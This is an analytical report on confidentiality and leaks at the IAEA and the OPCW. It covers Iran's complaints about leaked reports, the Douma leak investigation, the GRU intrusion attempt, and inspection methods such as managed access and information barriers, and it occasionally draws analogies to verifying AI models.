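In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo stole contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts from an IAEA server and posted them online. The IAEA confirmed the theft, said the server was an old one it had already shut down, and believed that no sensitive safeguards information had been taken. The same month, the Associated Press published a diagram that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion, which it said came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. The diagram was part of the intelligence the IAEA was examining, so a government probably leaked its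 own evidence.

Physicists quickly found an error in the diagram, which led to a dispute over whether it was genuine. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) criticised safeguards specialists for changing the inspection system over the previous decade without explaining the changes to outsiders or even to member states. This lack of explanation made leaks more influential, because governments that did not understand how the agency judged evidence could hardly tell how much one diagram mattered.

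In August 2015 the Associated Press published a leaked draft of an arrangement between the IAEA and Iran for Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Under the draft, Iranians would take photographs and environmental samples at the site themselves. The US Congress was then considering the nuclear deal that Iran had just reached with six powers, and critics used the draft to argue that Iran would be inspecting itself.

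Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, replied that this misrepresented the arrangement, which he called technically sound and consistent with the agency's usual practice. He also said he was legally obliged to keep it confidential, along with hundreds of similar arrangements with other members. The agency therefore couldn't publish the final text, which would have been the most useful answer. The published document was a draft, and nobody has publicly established who leaked it.

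The next major complaint concerned Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. In a letter of 2 December 2020, Iran told the agency that it planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges in the underground plant there. The agency informed its members, and Reuters reported the plan within two days of the letter. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, protested that the contents of a confidential letter had reached the media. The speed of the report supports the complaint, but the source could have been the secretariat or any of the governments it had informed.

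Iran had more reason than usual to worry about who knew its plans, even if they would appear in a public report a few months later. An explosion had damaged Natanz in July 2020, and assassins had killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, five days before the letter. Iran blamed Israel for the killing.

### The 13 proposals of 2021

On 4 February 2021 Iran set out its complaints in a 20-page letter to the new Director General, Rafael Grossi. Much of the letter concerned GovAtom, the agency's website for member governments. Iran claimed that more than 1,000 users could open reports on its nuclear programme through the site, including people who had left their countries' diplomatic missions but still had active accounts. It also objected that the UN Security Council released such reports before the Board had decided to publish them.

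The agency circulated the letter without comment, and the number of users remains Iran's claim. It is plausible, because the IAEA then had about 170 members, which would mean roughly six users each. The OPCW's secure system, by comparison, allows each government at most four named users. If Iran was right about the old accounts, they were the easiest problem to fix, because the agency could have closed them.

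Iran was less specific about the people it suspected. In its letter, it asked for an investigation of former officials and named Olli Heinonen, who had headed the Department of Safeguards, but it did not identify any secret he was supposed to have revealed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he breached confidentiality or gave informed commentary on public reports.

The letter ended with 13 proposals. The table groups related ones and shows who would probably have to act on them.

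| Iran's proposals | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Hold urgent meetings with Iran, and brief an Iranian delegation on how the agency protects information | Secretariat |
| Leave detailed findings out of reports and briefings, and mark all reports on Iran "confidential" | Secretariat, with the Board's acceptance |
| Publish reports only with Iran's consent | Board |
| Remind governments of their duties and investigate possible violations | Secretariat and member states |
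| Stop relying on GovAtom alone to distribute reports, and send them only to Board members | Secretariat and Board |
| Protect reports sent to the Security Council until their official release | Secretariat and Security Council |
| Create a procedure for complaints against current and former staff, and investigate Heinonen | Secretariat |
| Brief the Board and General Conference regularly, and add a detailed section on confidentiality to annual reports | Secretariat |
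| Consider a Confidentiality Commission like the OPCW's | Member states |

Several of these, such as a clear complaints procedure and regular information about breaches, would be reasonable for any inspected state. Sending reports only to the Board would reduce the number of readers considerably, but governments outside the Board would then have to rely on what its members told them.

The proposals on detail and publication would do more harm. A country under suspicion could keep unfavourable findings from the public by refusing consent. Iran also objected to the agency reporting nuclear material in grams. But whether a country could make a bomb depends largely on how much enriched uranium it has, so a report that omitted the quantity would be of little use to the Board.

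A Confidentiality Commission would give Iran somewhere to take its complaints, but it would probably struggle to identify a leaker. Any government with access could be responsible, and a panel appointed by those governments would need their cooperation to find out which one was.

### Stolen documents and claims of collusion

Iran has also been accused of obtaining the agency's secrets. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare answers to inspectors. The newspaper based its account on records that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive in 2018. At that point the evidence came from one of Iran's enemies, though Western intelligence officials and former inspectors had examined some of it.

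Three years later, in a report of 31 May 2025, the agency itself told the Board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said on 9 June that the matter dated back some years and that such conduct was incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. Iran rejected the report as political and said it relied on Israeli material. Public accounts of how Iran got the documents are less certain than the finding that it held them. A member of staff could have passed them on, or Iranian intelligence could have broken into a computer or obtained them from another government.

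This case is more serious for the agency than a leaked quarterly report, because documents from inside the secretariat can reveal which sites inspectors suspect, what evidence they have and what they plan to ask next. A country with that information can prepare a false explanation or clean a building before inspectors visit. It may also learn which governments are informing on it.

Iran made its own accusations in June 2025, when Iranian media published documents that they said came from a large collection of captured Israeli files. They claimed that the documents showed Grossi coordinating with Israel, and that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom it had then killed. The published material did not prove this, and Israel had other ways to learn the names, since several scientists were publicly known and Israel had seized Iran's own archive.

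On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials said the agency's report had prepared the way for the attack. Grossi denied that the report had caused the war and pointed out that its main contents were not new. That answers the charge, but a government planning an attack could still use a critical report to justify it.

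### The position in November 2026

The accusations have grown sharper since the United States and Israel began another offensive on 28 February 2026. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in early November that Grossi had in effect become an enemy of Iran and was passing information to its other enemies. *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), from the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina, reported no immediate response from the IAEA. The article did not identify any information that Grossi had passed on, so the charge remains an allegation.

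Journalists' early access to the reports is much better documented. On Friday 13 November the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran. The Associated Press had seen it by that afternoon, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Reuters had seen it too. In it, the agency was concerned that it lacked information on Iran's highly enriched uranium and could not visit the country's nuclear sites, including those that had been bombed. Iran had declared an enrichment plant in Isfahan in 2025 but had not let inspectors in.

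Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he called the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the agency's management. The report did leak, but Baghaei's explanation goes beyond the evidence. All the IAEA's members were entitled to the report by the time journalists quoted it, so a government could have shown it to the journalists without the secretariat's help.

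Iran told the agency that it remained committed to resuming safeguards in full once legal and practical conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). But Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks.

### Whether the leaks ended Iran's cooperation

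Iran's cooperation increased after the worst of the leaks, which suggests that leaks did not drive its decisions. The Parchin draft appeared in August 2015, and in January 2016 Iran voluntarily began to give inspectors the wider access set out in the Additional Protocol. The nuclear deal offered Iran relief from sanctions, which evidently mattered more than an embarrassing leak.

Iran's later reductions in cooperation also followed other events. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol under a law that its parliament had passed the previous December, after Fakhrizadeh's death. The law tied further steps to the lifting of sanctions. Iran's letter about confidentiality, dated less than three weeks before it stopped applying the protocol, may have helped to justify the decision, but it could not have led to the law.

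The July 2025 suspension had an even clearer trigger. Iran's parliament acted after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. In November 2026 Baghaei again complained that the agency had not named the attacks as the main cause of the disruption to its work. He criticised the leaks at about the same time, but Iran's stated obstacle to talks was the threat of more attacks.

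Leaks therefore look much more like a supporting argument for Iran's withdrawal than its cause. They still mattered, because each one gave Iranian opponents of inspections an example to cite, and the secretariat could not show that its own staff were innocent. The attacks also made the underlying fear more reasonable, since a government choosing what to bomb next could use a report that gives the state of a damaged plant or the amount of uranium that inspectors can no longer find.

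There is no public evidence that the attackers needed leaked IAEA reports. Natanz had been publicly known since 2002 and the other main enrichment plant, Fordow, since 2009, and Israel and the United States had extensive intelligence of their own. Both countries are also members of the agency and could read its reports without a leak, so stricter rules against disclosure to the press would not have kept the reports from them. To do that, the agency would have to give a hostile member less information than it gives others, and a body that did so could hardly remain universal.

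### Intelligence and reports have different readers

Carnegie and Carson's findings and Iran's complaints concern information that follows different paths. A government with intelligence about a secret plant can brief a few officials it has chosen and show them a document without leaving a copy. A report to the Board starts as a confidential document in the secretariat but then goes to diplomats from every member state, who send it to their capitals. The agency controls security in its own offices but has little influence over security in foreign ministries.

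A document is more likely to leak when more people can read it. If each reader independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a given document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with 20 readers and about 63% with 1,000, the number Iran claimed for GovAtom. Real readers are not equally likely to leak, and one government with a strong motive could leak every report even if most other readers handled reports carefully.

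Governments can also have more reason to leak a critical report on Iran than to leak their own intelligence. Leaking the report can increase pressure on Iran at little risk to the government that does it. If that government's intelligence leaks, it may lose an informant or a way of intercepting messages. It will sometimes accept that risk and publish the material, as probably happened with the diagram in 2012, but then it can choose what to reveal. Iran can't choose what is revealed when a report describing its facilities leaks.

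The documents that Iran collected do not fit neatly into either path. They were internal and had few intended readers, but that did not protect them from a determined intelligence service. A low count of known leaks can therefore mislead, because a leak to a newspaper is visible the same day, whereas a spy who copies a file will try to keep it secret. The agency reported this case to its Board only years after the event. Officials interviewed by Carnegie and Carson believed that sensitive information rarely leaks, which may be right about leaks to the press but too optimistic about espionage.

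The agency also has a stronger reason to protect information from governments that volunteer intelligence than information from the states it inspects. A government can stop volunteering intelligence at any time, and the agency would soon notice the loss, whereas an inspected state can stop providing information only by breaking its safeguards agreement or leaving the NPT. Iran has complained for more than two decades about leaks of the agency's reports, but the leaks have continued, and the agency has kept receiving intelligence about Iran from other members.

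## The OPCW's record: insider leaks and a foreign intrusion

The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside its secretariat and involved documents that only a few staff were entitled to read, whereas many governments already had the IAEA's reports on Iran when journalists obtained them. The people who publicised the OPCW documents wanted to show that the organisation had reached a false conclusion, so the dispute was partly about secrecy and partly about whether outsiders could trust findings they could not check.

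### The Douma attack and the leaked documents

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government for a chemical attack and bombed Syria a week later. Syria and its ally Russia denied that the government had used chemical weapons there.

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which establishes whether chemical weapons have been used in Syria, issued its final report on Douma on 1 March 2019. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon there, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019). *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) noted that the gas might have come from two yellow cylinders at the scene. That article appeared on Al-Bab, the website of Brian Whitaker, a journalist who rejects the claim that rebels staged the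 attack.

The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. A separate OPCW team investigated that from January 2021 to December 2022 and then blamed the Syrian government, according to the UN News article *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

The dispute centred on the cylinders because the rebels had no aircraft, so if the cylinders had fallen from the air, government forces or their allies must have dropped them. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped to measure one of the sites, concluded that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group that disputed the accusations against Syria, published his 15-page assessment on its website.

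More documents followed that autumn. In October 2019 Brendan Whelan, a former inspector who had worked on the Douma case, presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks published ten documents over several weeks from late November, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). The leaked papers also included a draft of the mission's interim report, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018). The draft was so unfinished that it had no document number.

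Whelan was the main author of the original draft, which was more than 100 pages long. The OPCW released a 34-page interim report in July 2018 and kept the rest for further analysis. The draft gave a non-chemical event as one possible explanation for the deaths in Douma and did not rule out a chemical attack, though according to Al-Bab, Whelan reportedly claimed that it had described Douma as a non-chemical event.

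### The confidentiality investigation

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an investigation in July 2019. His deputy, Odette Melono, led it with help from two external investigators, as she told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020). They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men Inspector A and Inspector B, although the public already knew they were Henderson and Whelan.

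The findings about Henderson are more detailed. In July 2018 he contacted companies without authorisation about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the mission's team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he engaged university professors anyway and let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them. More than a month later he got written permission from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. Henderson told this official that he would give the university only open-source material.

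The USB drive he gave the professors held documents and images that the OPCW then classified as Highly Protected, its highest level. He also used a personal Gmail account to send the professors drafts. He showed his assessment to at least seven people within the secretariat who did not need to know its contents.

Whelan's case mostly concerned conversations with staff. After leaving the OPCW at the end of August 2018, he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, including some who had no need to know it. The investigators also noted that as late as August 2019 he had tried to persuade staff to join his campaign against the final report.

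The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had given Henderson's assessment to the website. The OPCW therefore established several breaches of confidentiality but not the source of the leak that had prompted the inquiry. Henderson declined to be interviewed. Whelan replied with questions about the procedure and set conditions for reviewing the draft report, but the OPCW considered those conditions contrary to its rules.

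Some of this conduct is hard to defend, particularly misleading the professors and sending confidential work through a private email account. But scientists who doubt a result normally show it to colleagues or ask an outside specialist to check it. Under the need-to-know rule, either could be a violation, even when the colleague worked in the same building. A body that restricts informal checking needs a formal procedure for disagreement, or staff with serious doubts will have to choose between staying silent and breaching confidentiality.

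The investigation did not settle who was right about Douma. In June 2020 the secretariat told Syria that the investigation's scope did not include assessing the content of the leaked information (reply attached to Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). That limit was reasonable for a disciplinary investigation, because staff can break a secrecy rule and still be right about the science. When Arias presented the results, he called the inspectors' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", but the investigation supported only the narrower claim that the inspectors had not seen all the evidence.

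The OPCW rated the breaches as serious because, it said, they were deliberate and others had misused Henderson's assessment to question the organisation's competence and credibility. It did not identify any witness, company or state harmed by the disclosures. This reasoning was unwise, because an organisation that treats damage to its own reputation as an aggravating factor will struggle to convince critics that it is not punishing dissent.

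### Penalties and the tribunal's ruling

Both men had left by the time the investigation ended, so the OPCW was mostly limited to its mild penalties for former staff. It censured Whelan and another former employee, evidently Henderson, and barred Whelan from working for it again. The Confidentiality Commission does not accept cases from individuals, so Whelan took his complaint to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies.

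The tribunal ruled in Whelan's favour around November 2025, finding that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. It set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 disciplinary decisions against him and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. Whelan had originally asked for €350,000, Al-Bab reported.

The tribunal found that the OPCW had denied Whelan due process. It did not decide whether he had been right about Douma, though his supporters presented the ruling as proof that he had. The secretariat had told member states that it strictly followed its procedures, and Whelan needed about six years to show otherwise. An AI body might discipline evaluators in similar disputes, and unfair proceedings could discredit its confidentiality regime even if the evaluators did break its rules.

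### Evidence for and against suppression

The secretariat argued mainly that Henderson and Whelan knew only part of the case. The mission did most of its analytical work, studied many witness interviews and received sample test results in the last seven months of the investigation, after Whelan had left and Henderson had stopped supporting the mission. The secretariat added that Whelan had raised concerns about the draft interim report but had then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the version it released.

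In its written answers to Syria and Russia, the OPCW (2019) explained that specialists from three countries had also analysed the cylinders separately, using different methods. They found that the hole at one site matched a cylinder falling through the ceiling, and that the cylinder could then have hit the floor at a lower speed and bounced onto the bed where the team found it. Henderson did not have access to these studies. The investigative journalism site Bellingcat and other outside experts reviewed the leaked documents and concluded that they did not undermine the final report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*.

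The dissenters' best argument concerns toxicology rather than the cylinders. Whelan (2026) writes that German toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths when he and two colleagues consulted them in June 2018. The final report did not mention their opinion. According to ScheerPost's *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026), the OPCW admitted during the tribunal case that it had withheld both the opinion and the fact that it had consulted them. Both accounts come from Whelan's side of the dispute.

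If they are accurate, confidentiality is a poor excuse for the omission. The OPCW had good reason to protect the toxicologists' identities, but it could have summarised their opinion without naming them and explained why later evidence outweighed it. The omission kept readers of the final report from weighing an important objection, though it does not show that the mission's conclusion was wrong.

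There is also some evidence that managers did not want to hear the objections. Whelan wrote to Arias in March 2019 and later tried to arrange a meeting. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan then asked two former colleagues to pass on his concerns, the Director-General's chief of cabinet told them that Arias had instructed staff "to not engage with this person". Whelan quotes this from an email that he says the OPCW submitted to the tribunal.

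Henderson took his objections to members of the UN Security Council in early 2020. According to a summary published by the United Nations (2020), apparently of his statement, the team had serious misgivings by the time of the July 2018 interim report about whether a chemical attack had happened. The speaker denied being a whistleblower and wanted scientists and engineers to resolve the matter. The team's misgivings are compatible with a different conclusion in March 2019, after more evidence had arrived, but the OPCW could have made the change easier to understand by describing it.

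### How a confidential body can show that its findings are sound

The OPCW had strong reasons for some of its secrecy. It interviewed 39 witnesses, and when Syria, the government under suspicion, asked for details, the OPCW refused to confirm or deny whether any particular person was among them. It also declined to share blood samples that could identify the witnesses. Syrians who accused their own government could have faced reprisals.

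The drawback was that outsiders had to trust the mission's reading of the testimony. The *Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, written by critics of the investigation, complains that the mission merged all the witness statements into one account without analysing gaps and discrepancies. When Syria made a similar complaint, the secretariat replied that its summary had overlooked no statement. Nobody outside the organisation could tell who was right without reading the statements.

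Some of the evidence would have been easier to release. In April 2020 Syria asked for the three engineering studies, with names and addresses removed, so that it could compare them with Henderson's. The secretariat explained why it had been allowed to share information with its experts, but did not respond to the request for their reports. Redacted copies would have let independent engineers check the assumptions and calculations. They would probably have put no witness at risk, since the studies concerned steel, concrete and the damage to two buildings.

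Physical samples offer another way to check a finding. The mission gave Syria part of each environmental sample it took in Douma, so Syrian laboratories could run their own tests. Russia complained that the mission did this only under pressure and six months after finishing its work in the town. An early handover is more convincing, because critics can't claim that someone had time to tamper with the sample. For a disputed finding about an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be a second laboratory testing the same version of the model.

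A panel of outside scientists with security clearance could have reviewed the material that had to stay secret. Its members would have read the full file, including any dissenting opinion, and published a judgement on whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. Governments would have had to agree on who sat on the panel, and Russia and Syria might have rejected its answer anyway. But it would have given Henderson and Whelan a legitimate place to take their objections, and other governments a better reason than the secretariat's own assurance to believe the OPCW.

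### The attempted intrusion of April 2018

In the same month as the Douma attack, Russian intelligence officers tried to break into the OPCW's network. The organisation was also examining the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning.

Dutch officials made the operation public in October 2018. They said four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had arrived on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters on 13 April. The boot contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Dutch authorities stopped the operation and expelled the men. British officials supported this account, and American prosecutors charged the four and three other GRU officers. Russia denied wrongdoing, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov,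 called the visit a routine trip.

The car suggests that the officers needed to be close to the building, which made them easier to catch than if they had attacked over the internet. According to Al-Bab, Arias said this was not the first time someone had targeted the OPCW.

On 14 April, the day after the Dutch stopped the operation, Lavrov publicly read from a confidential laboratory report made for the Skripal case. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that BZ, not the Novichok nerve agent Britain had identified, had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratories' work.

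Lavrov probably did not get the report he read from the failed attempt in the car park. But a member state's foreign minister had disclosed confidential information from an OPCW investigation, and the organisation's policy sets no penalty for a government that does so. The OPCW could correct the misleading claim only by revealing more about its quality checks. An AI body could face the same problem if a government published one alarming test result without the control tests that explained it.

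Al-Bab also suspects that Russia saw Henderson's assessment before it became public, because a Russian letter of 26 April 2019 made very similar points about the cylinders. This is possible, but the similarity is weak evidence. Syria had already argued on 11 March that someone had moved a cylinder and placed it on the bed, and Russia could have taken the argument from its ally.

The OPCW responded to the growing threat with more spending and a review of its defences, though it has published few details. In November 2018 Arias told members that the draft 2019 budget covered investment in cybersecurity and physical security, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2018) gives no amount. In its annual report for 2019, the OPCW (2021) acknowledged that cyber-attacks had become more frequent and sophisticated. It had reviewed its cybersecurity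 and planned to modernise its technology and its controls on staff. In describing the review, it did not say whether any of the attacks had succeeded.

In response to the Douma leaks, the secretariat made confidentiality training compulsory for all employees and required them to confirm each year that they understood their obligations. It also began comparing its confidentiality rules with those of six other international organisations. Training can prevent careless mistakes, but it would probably not have stopped Henderson, who had received a direct instruction and ignored it.

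### Industrial secrets and the missing statistics

Most OPCW inspections have nothing to do with Syria or Russian intelligence. The organisation inspected industrial sites 241 times in both 2018 and 2019. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only 15 of these 482 inspections, so they seldom handled the material that could reveal most about a company's process. There appears to be no publicly known case of a company losing a trade secret through one of these inspections.

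The OPCW's general annual reports do little to confirm this good record. The confidentiality section of the 2018 report (OPCW, 2019) has two paragraphs on subjects such as training and security for missions. It does not mention the GRU operation, which Dutch officials had made public more than a year before the report came out. The 2019 section refers to "an internal investigation" but does not give the number of alleged breaches. Under the policy, that information belongs in a separate yearly report on confidentiality, so the omission does not mean that there were no alleged breaches.

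In the annual reports, the secretariat consistently withholds the name of one of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons. It calls the country only "a State Party", because its government wants its name treated as Highly Protected. Researchers have nevertheless long identified it as South Korea. Even when an organisation follows its confidentiality rules perfectly, outsiders can use other sources to work out what it is protecting.

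There is little evidence from companies. The International Council of Chemical Associations, which represents chemical manufacturers, held two coordination meetings with the OPCW in 2019 on making industry inspections more efficient and improving chemical safety and security. If members had been losing secrets, their association would probably have raised the matter, though perhaps in private. Continued cooperation is also weak evidence of trust, because companies in member states can't simply refuse an inspection.

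The lack of known breaches is weak evidence of security for a more basic reason, which is that successful thieves keep quiet. This applies to the IAEA too. The Douma leaks became known because someone wanted the documents to be read, and the GRU operation became known because it failed. A company whose production process was stolen might never notice, or might blame a former employee when a rival's product improved.

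Several companies could lose secrets through inspections without any of them reporting it. Suppose that one industrial inspection in 100 led to the loss of a secret, and that companies discovered and reported one loss in 20. The 482 inspections of 2018 and 2019 would then have led to about five losses, with a 79% chance that no company reported one. These rates are invented, but the result would be similar for any kind of theft that victims rarely detect.

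Audits give better evidence because they don't depend on a victim noticing the loss. An auditor can look for missing documents, accounts that should have been closed and staff who opened files without a reason. In 2019 the OPCW's internal auditors examined how one group of inspectors applied the confidentiality regime. They separately checked access controls on the Security Critical Network, one of the organisation's protected computer systems. The annual report lists both audits but not their results. The audited inspectors worked on the destruction of chemical weapons, not in commercial factories.

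## Trials of methods that limit what inspectors learn

A verification body can't leak a secret it never collected, so limiting what inspectors learn protects secrets even if spies are reading the body's files. This matters because successful thefts rarely come to light. But inspectors who see less may also miss a violation. Governments have tested how far they can limit what inspectors learn at chemical plants, military bases and nuclear sites, and researchers are now adapting some of these ideas to AI.

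### Trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention

While governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva, many of them tested the draft inspection rules at home. In these national trial inspections, officials and technical experts practised checking a real plant or military site. The negotiators reviewed the results carefully, according to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). Countries outside the Western alliance also took part, including Egypt (*Report on the national trial inspection*, 1990) and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic (*Report on a trial challenge inspection at a chemical facility*, 1990).

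In June 1989, West Germany tested a short check meant only to find out whether a plant was making any listed chemical it had not declared. According to Bernauer, the trial reportedly showed that inspectors could do this within a few hours and with high certainty. They would look more closely only if they found such a chemical. The chemical industry liked the idea of stopping early and suggested fixed points in each inspection at which the team could decide it had seen enough.

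Samples threatened trade secrets more than a quick look around a plant did. At the third American trial, in Monsanto's chemical plant in Luling, Louisiana, researchers tested whether soil, water and air could reveal the process inside a building, and from how far away. According to *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*, the substances they chose included an ingredient of the painkiller acetaminophen and an intermediate used to make the weedkiller Roundup. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later told US senators that soil and water from near rocket-propellant plants had been enough to work out classified details of the propellant. Keeping inspectors out of a building therefore gives little protection if they can take samples nearby and analyse them with such sensitive instruments.

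Britain concentrated on government sites. According to Hansard (1990), it had completed six practice challenge inspections in two years. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, that one member requests because it suspects another of a violation. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes four British trials at military sites that used random selective access, in which inspectors see only some of a site's buildings or rooms, chosen at random. The British concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store this way without learning its secrets.

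Choosing bunkers at random helps because the host can't know in advance which ones inspectors will enter. If a state hid chemical weapons in five of 100 bunkers and inspectors entered 20, they would have a 68% chance of opening at least one of the five, without seeing inside the other 80. If all the weapons were in a single bunker, the chance of finding them would fall to 20%.

East Germany proposed instead that inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results left doubts. It tried this out and described the trial in its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990). The United States later tested the approach in two trials of its own.

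Greco's review of the trials mentions no case of an inspector leaving with a secret. This is only mildly reassuring, because the host government had invited the inspectors in a national trial and they had little reason to steal anything.

In 1989 negotiators added a confidentiality annex, proposed by France, to the draft treaty. They also dropped a plan for a fourth list of chemicals, for highly toxic substances that nobody yet used as weapons. Companies had objected that inspections under this list could expose their pharmaceutical research, and the idea survived only as part of the second list. Another draft included a separate class for information that inspectors could not take off the site. The final OPCW policy has no such class, though it lets many documents stay at the plant.

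The most important change concerned challenge inspections, which several governments, including part of the US administration, wanted a right to refuse at sensitive sites. Under the final treaty, according to the arms-control website The Trench, a state can't refuse an OPCW-authorised inspection, but it can use managed access to limit what the inspectors see. The British trials probably made this compromise easier to accept.

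### Managed access in practice

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, records the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from Britain's trials. The host could provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, but had to prepare the site carefully. Hosts gained credibility by being open about everything that wasn't secret. But when a host seemed too helpful, inspectors became suspicious and felt that it was leading them.

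Walker advised inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anomalies and keep track of time. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, so an argument over one locked room leaves less time for the rest of the site.

Some treaties have reduced such arguments with physical rules. Greco explains that under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a host could keep a container closed if any of its dimensions was less than two metres, but had to declare whether it held any weapons that the treaty limited. A tank would not fit in a container that small, so inspectors lost little by leaving it closed. A size rule would not help with an AI model, because its weights fit on a pocket-sized drive.

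It is also easier to confirm that something is absent than to examine something that is present. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) tested this at a Swiss site in its *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023). Inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that the items they examined were not nuclear, and they learned nothing about weapon design because no weapon was there. An AI body could similarly confirm that a building contained no advanced chips without asking what the other computers there were doing.

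Managed access has had less testing under hostile conditions. Tucker lists eight countries that had held trial challenge inspections, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member requested a real one in the convention's first five years. The OPCW has since said that its staff train for such inspections but that nobody has yet required one. The trials used teams of about ten people. A large industrial site might need many more, and each extra inspector would need an escort.

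### Chemical analysis that reports only relevant chemicals

The OPCW has built a similar limit into its instruments. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the company's own staff take the samples at an industrial plant, following the company's safety rules. The purpose of sampling is to check that the plant has no undeclared chemicals from the convention's lists.

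The inspectors' portable instrument separates a sample into its component chemicals, breaks their molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. The pattern of masses identifies each chemical. A full set of patterns could reveal much of a company's recipe, so the software compares them with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and shows the inspectors only whether it has found a match.

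Smithson criticised this arrangement in *Still Rudderless*, two years after the convention took effect. The library was incomplete, so a sample that returned a "no" could still contain a listed chemical missing from the library. After a "yes", inspectors did not know whether they had found a chemical weapon or one of its ingredients. A full analysis at an independent laboratory could answer both questions, but American law banned sending samples abroad, and Smithson reported that two other governments planned to copy the ban.

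The convention's lists can also become outdated. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents only after the Salisbury poisoning, and until then a search limited to listed chemicals would have missed them. An AI test that reported only dangers from an agreed list would have the same weakness, and new AI capabilities appear much more often than new nerve agents.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for nine years when the OPCW first tried routine sampling at companies' plants. The 18-month trial started in July 2006 at plants handling chemicals on the convention's second list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

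### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

A nuclear warhead is a harder case because almost any useful measurement of it is secret. Plutonium emits gamma rays at particular energies, and a detailed recording of them can reveal the plutonium's composition and something about the materials around it. Nuclear powers may not pass such details to inspectors from other countries, because the NPT forbids them to help anyone else acquire a weapon.

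An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows the inspector only what the parties have agreed to reveal. The UK government (2010) explained that the simplest form takes data from a detector, checks them against criteria set in advance and gives a pass or a fail.

Suppose two countries want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon. A device first checks for the gamma rays of plutonium. It then measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium in weapons normally contains little plutonium-240, so the countries might agree that a ratio below 0.1 passes. Finally, a neutron detector helps to estimate the mass, which must exceed an agreed minimum. A green light comes on if the container passes all three tests, and a red one if it doesn't. The device then erases its data, so the inspector never learns whether the ratio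 was, for example, 0.05 or 0.07.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed tests of this kind in the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. The three parties drafted much of a legal agreement but never concluded it. American and Russian laboratories continued the technical work and demonstrated a device in the Russian nuclear city of Sarov in 2009.

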